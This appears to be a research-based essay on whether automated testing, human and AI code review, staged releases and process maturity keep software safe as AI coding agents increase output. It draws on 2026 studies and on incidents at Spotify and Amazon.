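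## Does automated testing decide the outcome?

An agent might do well in one project and badly in another partly because the projects' automated tests differ. For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis planted tens of thousands of small faults, such as a reversed comparison, in code affected by 145 pull requests to three widely used Python projects. The projects' own tests caught 59% of the faults in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas.

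Some of the planted faults may not have changed how the program behaved. Excluding those that even a purpose-written test failed to catch raises the shares caught to about 78%, 74% and 21%. At those rates, if the same agent introduced 100 such faults in each project, about 22 would get past SciPy's tests and 79 would get past pandas'. These figures don't describe whole projects, because Charoosaei and colleagues chose pull requests that the tests did not fully cover, and in pandas they looked only at the code that reads and writes data.

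### What each layer does

Unit tests and integration tests both raise the catch rate. A unit test checks one small piece of a program by itself. At the online shop whose agent introduced the double discount, a unit test might confirm that the discount function returns the right total. It would pass, because the function works correctly and the fault is that the payment page calls it twice. An integration test, such as the one that reloads the payment page, checks several pieces together. It would catch the fault, but integration tests run more slowly and break more easily than unit tests.

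Continuous integration runs the tests automatically on every proposed change and can block the merge if any fail. It catches only defects that the tests can detect, but it stops developers from skipping the tests. If a firm's tests detect 80% of defects and developers run them on only 60% of changes, the firm catches 48% of defects. Continuous integration would raise that to 80%.

Once someone has written a test, it can check every later change at almost no cost, whereas a reviewer has to read each one. Reading 1,000 extra changes a month takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Running the tests on them might cost $200, at 20 cents a run. The saving is smaller if the extra changes add new features, because those need new tests.

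The remaining layers act after a defect has escaped, so they reduce the harm it does. Suppose a defect costs a firm $10,000 an hour once every customer has the new version. If engineers take two hours to notice and reverse it, the firm loses $20,000. If the firm releases to 1% of customers first and takes four hours to notice, it loses $400. If it notices only 60% of defects at that stage and the rest reach every customer, the average loss is $8,400, so total losses would still fall even if twice as many defects escaped.

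The work involved in staged releases depends on the number of releases, not changes, and one release can carry many changes. ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things* describes how the music service Spotify sends nightly versions of its app to employees and outside volunteers, and tracks crash rates before the general release. But when a release with many changes causes a problem, engineers have to work out which change was responsible. Time also limits the number of releases. A firm that watches each release for four hours before starting the next can fit in only six a day.

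Monitoring shortens the time a defect does damage. Its running cost depends mainly on how many services the firm operates, though more failures mean more alarms for people to investigate. Automatic reversal shortens the damage further by restoring the previous version of the software when, say, errors exceed 2% for five minutes, without waiting for an engineer. But it doesn't recover deleted records or undo a data leak.

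### How many tests agents write

Agents seem to write tests at least as often as people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed signs of an agent's involvement with 95,759 that did not, across 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high if an agent was involved. In a project where 60% of pull requests without agents change tests, about 71% of those with agents would do so.

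Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in coverage, the share of the new code that the tests run, in the 95 repositories where they could measure it. However, pull requests with agents were less likely to modify or delete old tests, which could leave outdated tests in place. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour, because the agents responded to failures.

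Even if agents match people, much of their code may go untested. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* that half of the agents' pull requests that changed program code included no changes to tests. In the projects they could run, existing tests covered 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. When agents did change tests along with the code, coverage improved in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the Java changes already had full coverage, but in Python the agents often added tests that did not run the lines they had changed.

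Tests were especially weak on error handling. In Python, they missed 81% of the new lines that deal with errors. This code runs when something else goes wrong, such as a payment provider failing to respond, so a fault in it can stay hidden until an outage and then make the outage worse.

### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

Coverage measures whether a test runs a line of code, not whether the test checks for the right result. Suppose the shop wants a 20% code and a 10% code to apply one after the other, so that a $100 order costs $72. The agent misunderstands and adds the discounts together, which makes the price $70. If it then writes a test that checks for $70, the test passes and the faulty code counts as fully covered. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, calls this the "self-grading loop".

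In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five AI models solve short programming tasks, kept faulty solutions that were hard to detect, and asked for tests in two ways. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model started a new conversation and saw only the task description. Average coverage was above 95% for every model in both cases, so it could not explain the gap.

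Independent tests were clearly better than tests written by a model that had seen the faulty code, but they still let 75 of 100 faults through, compared with 86. Showing the model the description alongside the code helped very little, and asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests did not close the gap. The faults were deliberately difficult and the models were mostly small, so a firm's own agent would probably have different rates.

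A test can also make an existing fault harder to remove. Charoosaei and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write tests for code containing planted faults that the projects' own tests had missed. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and exposed the fault. Many test-writing tools would have discarded those useful tests because they keep only tests that pass.

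In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary function call produce an error, and the new test passed only if that error occurred. An engineer who repaired the function would see the test fail and might conclude the repair was wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues found that between 83% and 91% of such tests would still fail if the fault were repaired at the end of the project history they followed. The researchers assumed that developers accepted the tests without checking them, and they created the faults by altering code mechanically instead of using mistakes an agent had made by itself.

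More capable models may be no less prone to this. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that the models best at writing correct tests were also the most easily misled by faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two rates. This may be because a model that is better at working out what code does is also better at writing tests that match the code's faulty behavior.

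A clear written requirement improves automated tests. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results for ten real bugs, and their answers agreed more with the requirement than with the program they were testing. But the researchers had written each requirement by describing the eventual fix, so the models had a better description than a firm would normally have before it found the bug. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that working from a written specification improved fault detection, but not enough to make the tests reliable.

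Agents may also copy flaws from existing tests. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for instance because it depends on the order in which a database returns its results. Language models tend to follow the conventions of the tests they see, so an agent working among flaky tests could well write more of them. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added flakiness to existing tests before showing them to a model.

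Even rare random failures cause frequent false alarms in a large set of tests. If each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in 10,000 runs, about 10% of sound changes will trigger a false alarm, and if each fails once in 1,000 runs, about 63% will. Developers then get used to rerunning the tests until they pass, which also lets through real faults that cause only occasional failures.

### What got past Spotify's checks

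Spotify has published its own account of how its safeguards coped with a large increase in changes. In June 2026, its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reported that more than 99% of its engineers used AI coding tools every week and that pull requests had become 76% more frequent. By October, according to InfoQ, the company was reporting that monthly merged changes had more than doubled.

Spotify had automated much of its maintenance before it had agents, and it merges most of these changes without human review once they pass safety checks. Tyson Singer, its head of technology and platforms, describes the results in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026). Agents helped Spotify move its backend services to a new version of Java in three days. But this year an automated upgrade of a software component passed every check, then failed in the live system and affected users. Spotify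 responded by strengthening its safeguards, expanding its capacity to roll back changes, and scheduling automated changes for hours when the responsible team is at work. The scheduling suggests that Spotify still expects to need people when the checks miss something.

Other problems would have been hard to catch by testing any single change. On 24 June, podcast episodes that normally appeared within minutes took hours. A scheduled job was competing with new episodes, a recent quality improvement had increased the computing each episode needed, and a bug had cut the system's throughput by about 10%.

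Such changes can be harmless until they all combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system can do 100 units of work an hour and new episodes require 80. The scheduled job adds 10 units, the quality improvement raises the work for new episodes to 88, and the bug cuts capacity to 90. The system can handle any one or two of these changes. With all three, it has 98 units of work to do each hour and can do only 90, so a queue builds up. Spotify has since fixed the bug, added capacity, given new episodes priority and started monitoring the whole process from upload to publication.

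Singer also reports that individual releases of the mobile app could look healthy while small regressions built up. If each release made the app 0.5% slower, an alarm set to detect a 2% slowdown between releases would never go off, yet after 20 releases the app would be about 10% slower. To catch this, a firm has to compare new versions with much older ones. The more often it releases, the sooner the slowdown becomes large.

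Singer argues that AI-written code is not inherently worse and that the pace of change strained the company's systems. This may be right, but a handful of incidents can't show whether incidents became more or less frequent, or whether the new safeguards worked. In July, Spotify had acknowledged a two-month series of reliability problems for podcast creators. In October it announced that its technology, "Proven at Spotify", was "now yours", so it may also have a commercial reason to present its engineering well.

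### DORA's seven capabilities and stability

In its 2025 survey, DORA linked seven of 15 candidate practices to larger benefits from AI. Automated testing is not among the seven, although two of them are closely related to release safeguards. One is version control, which records every change so that a team can undo it. The other is a good internal platform, the shared tools that a company's developers use to build, test and release software.

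| Capability | What AI adoption went with when the capability was strong |
|---|---|
| Clear, well-communicated policy on AI | Larger gains in individual effectiveness and organizational performance, less friction and, with less certainty, larger gains in throughput |
| Healthy data systems | Larger gains in organizational performance |
| Internal data that AI tools can use | Larger gains in individual effectiveness and code quality |
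| Strong version control | Larger gains in individual effectiveness (frequent saving of changes) and team performance (frequent rollbacks) |
| Working in small batches | Larger gains in product performance and less friction, but slightly smaller gains in individual effectiveness |
| Focus on users | Larger gains in team performance |
| Good internal platforms | Larger gains in organizational performance, but more friction |

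DORA did not show that any of these capabilities weakened the link between AI and unstable releases. It suspects that AI makes releases less stable partly because large batches are hard to review, yet it did not report a weaker link among teams that worked in small batches. Only a focus on users reversed the direction of an effect. Where teams paid little attention to users, AI adoption went with worse team performance. This suggests that AI helps a team only if the team focuses on users, but the outcome measured was people's rating of their team, not safety.

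Good platforms were associated with slightly more instability, whether or not teams used AI. DORA interprets this as risk compensation, meaning that teams may accept more small failures when they can recover quickly. Its measure of instability leaves out recovery time, which DORA counts as part of throughput. Suppose a platform cuts the average outage from 60 minutes to 5 and teams respond by having 12 failures a year instead of 10. DORA's measure of instability would rise, but customers would have one hour of outages a year instead of ten.

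The rollback result is also hard to interpret, because DORA asked how often people used rollbacks, and teams with more failures have more reason to use them. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether release safeguards reduce harm. In the foreword, the researcher Gene Kim describes an AI trial at Adidas in which teams with fast feedback and loosely connected systems became 20% to 30% more productive, while teams tied to a slower central system gained little or nothing. That fits the idea that quick testing complements AI, but the trial result measures output rather than harm.

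### Which faults make testing a precondition

None of these studies compared incidents at firms with good tests and firms with poor tests after both had adopted the same agent. The argument that testing is a precondition therefore relies on how the safeguards work and how many faults they catch.

The case that testing decides the outcome is strongest for faults that break something that used to work. The hypothetical firm that doubled its changes had to catch 90% of defects to break even. If its tests caught 78% of them, as SciPy's did with the planted faults, its reviewers would need to catch about 55% of the rest. If its tests caught only 21%, as pandas's did, its reviewers would need to catch about 87% of a much larger number. Few reviewers could do that with twice as much to read, so good tests are nearly essential for any firm that lets agents produce more than people can check. A firm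 that limits its agents to what its reviewers can read carefully may manage without good tests.

Additional tests are much less useful for catching a misunderstood request if the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests. A person or separate agent that has not seen the code has to work out the expected result from the request. If the request is ambiguous, only the person who made it can say what they meant.

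Staged release and monitoring matter more than tests before merging for catching overloads and harmful combinations of changes, because these faults may appear only with real customers and traffic. They work only if the firm monitors something that would reveal the fault and the damage is reversible. If a release to 1% of customers leaks their data, rolling it back does not undo the leak. The firm still has to rely on limiting the agent's permissions to guard against harmful actions that bypass pull requests, such as deleting a live database.

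## Can human review keep up with agents?

Tests check only what somebody thought to test, but a reviewer can object to a change for reasons nobody wrote down. At the online shop, a reviewer might remember that the marketing team wanted the two discounts to apply one after the other, or notice that the agent's code copies customers' addresses into a log that hundreds of employees can read. In both cases the code runs without errors. Reviewers also object to code that works today but will be hard to change safely, such as a second copy of the discount rules that someone will forget to update.

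### Review and defects before agents

The best-known evidence that review reduces defects dates from when people wrote all the code. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases of the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component (a directory of code), they calculated the share of changes that had been reviewed and counted the defects developers fixed in the six months after release. They adjusted for other likely causes of defects, including the component's size, its earlier defects and how many people had made only occasional changes to it.

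Components with more reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. The raw counts were also mixed. In Qt 5.1.0, 11% of fully reviewed components had a defect after release, compared with 35% of the rest. In ITK, fully reviewed components were more likely to have a defect, at 16% compared with 4%.

The amount of discussion predicted defects more consistently. McIntosh and colleagues separately analyzed components whose changes had all been reviewed, and three releases had enough data for this. In all three, components had more defects when reviewers had approved more of the changes without comment. Approving one's own changes was associated with more defects in one release, and so was approving changes faster than 200 lines an hour.

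The study's most quoted estimate is that poor participation in review adds as many as five defects to a component. This is a worst case, because the calculation rounds fractions up, so a prediction of 4.1 defects counts as five. The cause is also uncertain, since a neglected component may get both careless code and careless reviews. Better reviews alone would then help less than the estimate suggests.

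Reviewers' expertise also seems to matter. McIntosh extended the work in *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices* and found that expertise was linked to defects too. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* reports that across six releases of Qt and OpenStack, defects after release were more likely where more of the reviewers lacked expertise in the code.

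### Why reviewers fall behind so suddenly

A team can cope with a growing number of changes for months and then fall badly behind within weeks. The simplest model of a queue shows why. It has one reviewer, changes that arrive at random and reviews that vary in length. Utilization is the share of the reviewer's available time that the incoming work takes up. On average, a new change finds utilization ÷ (1 − utilization) others ahead of it, which is one at 50% and nine at 90%. Adding the time to review the change itself gives

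average time in the system = service time ÷ (1 − utilization)

If a review takes 30 minutes on average, the results are:

| Utilization | Average time from submission to decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 5 hours |
| 95% | 10 hours |

These are hours of reviewing time, so someone who reviews for two hours a day would take five days to clear ten hours. At 100% of capacity or more, the queue grows without limit. If 10 changes arrive each day and the reviewer can handle 8, then 40 will be waiting after 20 working days. Several reviewers who share one queue can run closer to full capacity before waits become long, but their queue also grows without limit once they reach it.

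Suppose an agent doubles the number of changes. A reviewer who was busy 45% of the time is now busy 90% of the time, and the average wait for a decision rises from 55 minutes to 5 hours. A reviewer who was busy 60% of the time can't keep up. Two firms with the same agent and the same growth in output could therefore have very different review delays because one firm's reviewers had more spare time to begin with.

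Agents' changes may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If review time rose in proportion, the reviewer who started at 45% would end up at slightly over 100%.

An overloaded reviewer can let changes wait, approve some unread or skim them all. Skimming is tempting because everyone sees delays shrink within a week, while the extra defects it lets through may take months to appear. If a reviewer is busy 90% of the time, cutting each review from 30 minutes to 15 lowers that to 45% and cuts the average time to a decision from 5 hours to 27 minutes.

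### How one firm doubled its output

He and colleagues studied a company where output grew this fast. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

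The company handled the extra work mainly by shifting much of the reviewing from people to AI and beginning to approve some changes automatically. The table applies the percentages from He and colleagues to the 3.1-fold growth in the company's total pull requests.

| For every 100 pull requests before the growth | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
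| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| AI reviewed it (may overlap with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes, so they did more careful reviewing in total. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Careful review also remained slower than it had been before the growth, when the slowest tenth of changes with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped careful review.

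The share of pull requests that were reversed fell slightly, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the total number of reversals probably rose by somewhat less than threefold. Part of that growth came from having more active developers.

The share of changes that were reversed is a crude measure because it misses most defects and incidents. Developers may also reverse fewer bad changes if fewer people read the code and notice what is wrong with it. The fact that the share did not rise therefore doesn't show that the human reviews had been preventing little harm, and the AI reviewers may have replaced them well. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones made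 by AI. They found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence against a wave of new defects.

This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, so others may not get the same growth. But its shift away from human review is not unusual. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its data from public projects got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest.

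### Much more code, few extra releases

When people remain responsible for the later stages of the work, they limit how much of the extra code reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of edits). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

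Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks such as review and release management. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model of this kind, with one stage and equal weights, tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

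A bottleneck can protect users by keeping unchecked code from reaching them, but it can also make each release riskier. If commits rise 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, the average release contains about twice as many commits, so engineers have more to search through when a release fails. The study measured output and had only indirect measures of quality, app ratings and downloads, so it can't show which effect is larger.

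According to MIT Sloan, AI's effect on productivity depends on whether it eases these later constraints. How a firm eases them matters for safety. Adding reviewers and dropping the review requirement would both shorten the queue, but only adding reviewers would maintain the catch rate.

### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what reporters learned from internal documents. According to the Financial Times, a briefing note listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president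 responsible, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. The note Orosz quotes also contained the rule about senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a narrower denial, that it is inaccurate to say these engineers now need senior approval for every AI-assisted change. That would leave room for a rule covering only some of those changes.

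The two accounts of the outages overlap more than they appear to. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice could be making an "AI-assisted change" without using any AI-written code. Amazon's statement also covers incidents from about one week, while the deleted reference concerned a pattern over several months. But Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the bad advice. Neither account gives the number of incidents before and after Amazon's engineers began using these tools, so the case can't show whether AI made the site less reliable.

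Research on reviewers' expertise gives some support to senior approval, but requiring it concentrates the work on few people. Suppose a senior engineer sets aside 15 hours a week to approve junior colleagues' changes, each of which takes 20 minutes. At 40 changes a week, the engineer is busy 89% of that time, and a change gets a decision after an average of 3 reviewing hours. With four more changes a week, the average rises to 15 reviewing hours, or a full week. A firm that wants senior approval therefore has to restrict it to the riskiest changes or limit how many changes its junior engineers submit.

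### What a reviewer gains by refusing a change

In code review, much of what people call a firm's safety culture depends on incentives. A careful reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each of ten changes a week needs five hours. A colleague who approves each in 5 minutes needs less than one, and can use the other four hours to write more code. If their manager counts merged changes, the colleague looks more productive, and someone else may have to deal with any defects missed in review.

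The company in He and colleagues' study had a target of this kind. Its typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Overload could have caused this without any change in incentives. The target doesn't seem to have made developers split their work to raise the count, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. Gerrit, the review tool used by the projects in McIntosh and colleagues' study, lets a team block a merge until at least one reviewer and one tester have approved it. This protects users only if authors cannot approve their own work or look for a more lenient reviewer. Refusing is also easier if somebody has to answer for the change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests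 less than human ones. It concludes that reviewers want a clearly accountable person behind such changes, though it relied on what people said and did not observe their reviews.

Incentives can also affect whether an engineer uses an agent at all. A manager at Meta told Orosz that each engineer's use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, had become a data point in performance ratings. Heavy use alone does not help or hurt a rating, but people with low impact and low use stand out as poor performers. An engineer who thinks an agent is unsuitable for, say, payment code has a personal reason to use it anyway.

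Amazon revised its guidance for engineers in October 2026. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, stresses outcomes over the choice of tools, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that the company warned that more AI use doesn't necessarily mean better work. According to the memo quoted by Neely (2026) in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, if current AI tools do not help engineers' work, "that is a finding, not a failing". But the memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. An engineer who reports that an agent is unsafe for some task could end up among these low adopters. None of these accounts links the incentives to incident numbers.

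### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested them on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The AI had to find the bug without being told there was one. The best model identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments on each change. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. The best model from five months earlier found 47.7%.

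Half of these bugs had got past human reviewers and were found only after the merge. The best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of them. This is the most encouraging result for safety because it concerns defects that escaped human review. However, AI review would not necessarily have prevented the same share of escaped defects, because the test excludes bugs that nobody found and developers might have ignored a correct comment.

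The study also reports that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs found before and after merging, so the 50% reflects that choice and not a measured human catch rate. The 82.1% depends on the same choice, because it adds the 64.2% of the other half that the AI caught. It also assumes that people would review just as carefully if they knew an AI was checking too.

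The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs not visible in the changed lines. They also scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from one large company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. Some accepted misleading descriptions of what a change did, which is especially dangerous when another agent wrote the description. People were better at spotting hard-to-maintain code, while the AI was better at finding severe bugs. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, AI-written reviews helped experts find only minor problems. But that experiment measured what people found after reading the AI's comments, and an AI can find a serious bug without its comments helping people find it.

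AI comments also take time to read. The best model made about six per change. At 2,000 changes a month and two minutes per comment, checking them all would take about 400 hours, more than the 250 hours needed to read 1,000 changes at 15 minutes each. The study did not measure how many of the comments were wrong. It cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

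A firm that uses both AI and human reviewers can catch more defects by giving people the riskiest changes. At the hypothetical firm, the agent doubled output to 2,000 changes and 100 defects a month, and human reviewers can read only half of the changes. Without an AI reviewer, 60 defects escape, compared with 10 before the firm adopted the agent. If an AI reviewer catches 72% of all defects and people catch 80% of the remaining defects in the half they read, about 17 escape. If the firm can also identify the half of its changes that contains 80% of the defects and send that half to people, about 10 escape, the same as before the agent.

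That result depends heavily on how well the AI reviewer works on the firm's code. If it catches only 50% of defects, 18 escape even when people read the riskier half. A firm can estimate its own reviewer's catch rate with the study's method, by tracing past bugs to the changes that introduced them and checking how many the AI reviewer finds.

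## Does process maturity protect an organization?

Tests and reviews protect a firm only if people keep using them when they are busy. Process maturity, the extent to which an organization defines, follows, measures and improves its working methods, should make that more likely. The best-known scale for it is the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began developing in 1986. *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) says that immature organizations often cut back on reviews and testing when a project falls behind schedule. If agents double the number of changes, such a firm may drop its checks even though it needs them more.

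### The five levels

| Level | Name | What the organization does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Improvises. Success depends on individuals, and projects abandon their plans in a crisis |
| 2 | Repeatable | Plans each project from experience with similar ones and tracks its costs, schedule and requirements |
| 3 | Defined | Documents a standard process, trains everyone in it and adapts it to each project |
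| 4 | Managed | Measures quality and productivity, sets numerical targets and investigates unusual results |
| 5 | Optimizing | Traces defects to their causes and changes the process to prevent them |

At a level 1 online shop, whether anyone catches the agent's double discount depends on who happens to review it. At level 3, someone reviews every change, and the process defines what has to be true before the change is finished. At level 4, the shop knows what share of defects its reviews usually catch, so it would notice if that share fell after it adopted the agent. At level 5, it would also work out why nobody had tested reloading the payment page, and require such a test for every page that takes money.

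### Fewer and less severe defects, before agents

Research from before AI agents generally links higher maturity levels to fewer defects, but much of it comes from one firm. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products developed by a large IT firm and found higher quality at higher levels. *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari) reports that a 1% higher maturity score went with 1.589% higher quality. By that estimate, moving from level 2 to level 3 (a 50% higher score) would raise quality by about 90%. This is only a rough guide, because the levels are a ranking and level 3 isn't actually 50% more mature than level 2.

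*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an early version of the research, found that each round of improvement raised quality by less than the one before. It measured defects found before the customer accepted the software. A companion study of about 33 products, *Process Maturity and Software Quality* (Harter and Slaughter, 2000), also covered defects found after acceptance. Higher maturity was associated with better quality at every stage, but the evidence was weakest, and only borderline significant, for live use.

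The improvement at Motorola was larger. Agrawal and Chari cite a report that defects in one of its software units fell 86%, from 890 per million lines of code at level 2 to about 126 at level 5.

However, harm can fall less than the number of defects does. At Hewlett-Packard, a nine-year improvement programme cut defects about sixfold but cut critical and serious ones only 2.5-fold. If a fifth of the defects were critical or serious at the start, nearly half would have been at the end.

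*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) found that a smaller share of defects were severe when process maturity was higher. The study examined 7,545 defects in an inventory system that one firm built over 20 years, during which the firm rose from maturity level 1 to level 5. It counted a defect as severe if it crashed the system or stopped an important function from working. In the study's model of an average project, the severe share of defects found in live use falls from 80% at level 1 to 26% at level 5.

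This is the share of escaped defects that were severe, so it can fall even if the number of severe defects does not. If 100 defects escaped at each maturity level, severe ones would fall from 80 to 26. But the share would also fall to 26% if the firm still had 80 severe defects and recorded 228 minor ones instead of 20. Recording more minor defects is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the customer checked how the firm classified defects and other studies had found fewer defects overall at higher levels.

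The firm reached level 5 only in its final years, so better tools or growing familiarity with the system could also have helped. Harter and colleagues tested for effects of team experience and staff turnover and found neither significant. They could not compare the firm with a similar one that stayed at level 1.

A higher level also mattered more on some projects than on others. On large projects, the share of defects found during development that were severe fell from 69% at level 1 to 44% at level 5, but it barely changed on small or simple ones. The severe share fell from 64% to 47% when the customer's requirements were clear, but only from 63% to 59% when they were unclear. This suggests that a careful process can't make up for a vague request, which may also be true when the request goes to an agent. Among defects found in live use, however, the severe share fell by about as much whether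 or not the requirements were clear.

### What agents did to open-source code on average

For AI agents, the evidence concerns code quality, not defects in live use. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used a difference-in-differences design to compare 518 public repositories that adopted coding agents, mostly in mid-2025, with similar repositories that had not adopted them or did so only later.

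Static-analysis warnings rose by roughly 18% and cognitive complexity by roughly 39%. Static-analysis tools scan code without running it and flag likely faults, security weaknesses and poor style. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, and it rises when one condition is placed inside another, for example. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code, so these increases should not simply reflect larger projects.

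The benefits depended on whether developers already used AI. In the 401 repositories where agents were the first detectable AI tool, commits rose by 36%. In the 117 where developers had already used an AI-assisted code editor, commits rose by only 3%, yet complexity rose at least as much as in the first group.

Both measures are only proxies for harm, and a warning may concern only style. Complexity is still a reasonable concern, because people are more likely to make mistakes when they change code they find hard to follow. Some of the increase may have had other causes, because in the projects that already used AI editors, complexity was higher than expected two months before the first pull request from an agent.

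### A few pages of instructions

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) split the same repositories by how their teams had set up AI tools. Many agents read instruction files that a team saves alongside its code. A file might tell the agent which commands run the tests and forbid it to edit the payment code. Without such files, the agent knows the team's conventions only if someone explains them each session or it works them out from the code.

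The researchers defined four levels according to the most advanced kind of file in the repository:

| Level | Files in the repository | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None for AI tools | 236 |
| 2 | Background for the agent, such as rules, settings, coding standards or a description of the system's design | 210 |
| 3 | Reusable abilities, such as specialized agents, saved commands or guides to particular tasks | 23 |
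| 4 | Workflows in which several agents pass work to one another, or logs of agents' work | 40 |

Software assigned the levels based on file names and contents. When three people labelled files from 35 of the repositories by hand, their labels led to the same level in 34.

236 repositories had no such files and 273 had at least one. The main comparison covers only the 396 repositories where agents were the first AI tool, 214 without the files and 182 with them. Most of the repositories that had used other AI tools earlier had the files, so including them would have mixed up the effect of the files with the effect of earlier AI use.

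| Change after adopting agents | Without files | With files |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines of code added | +48% | +69% |

Suppose two projects would each have had a complexity score of 1,000 without agents. With agents, the project without files would reach about 1,530 and the project with files about 1,270. The increase is about twice as large without the files, but the resulting code is only about 20% more complex than the other project's.

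Both groups got worse, so on these measures the files would at best be a complement to the agent, not a precondition. Complexity did not clearly rise at levels 3 and 4, but those levels together contain only 63 repositories. At level 4, despite more elaborate instructions, the share of duplicated lines rose by 31%.

### Other explanations for the gap

Chance could explain the difference between the groups. Complexity clearly rises within each group, but the gap between the two increases is only about 1.3 times its standard error (how much an estimate typically varies by chance). If the files made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in nearly one comparison in five. For the gap in warnings, the figure is about two in five. This calculation is rough because it treats the two estimates as independent, although both groups share the same comparison projects.

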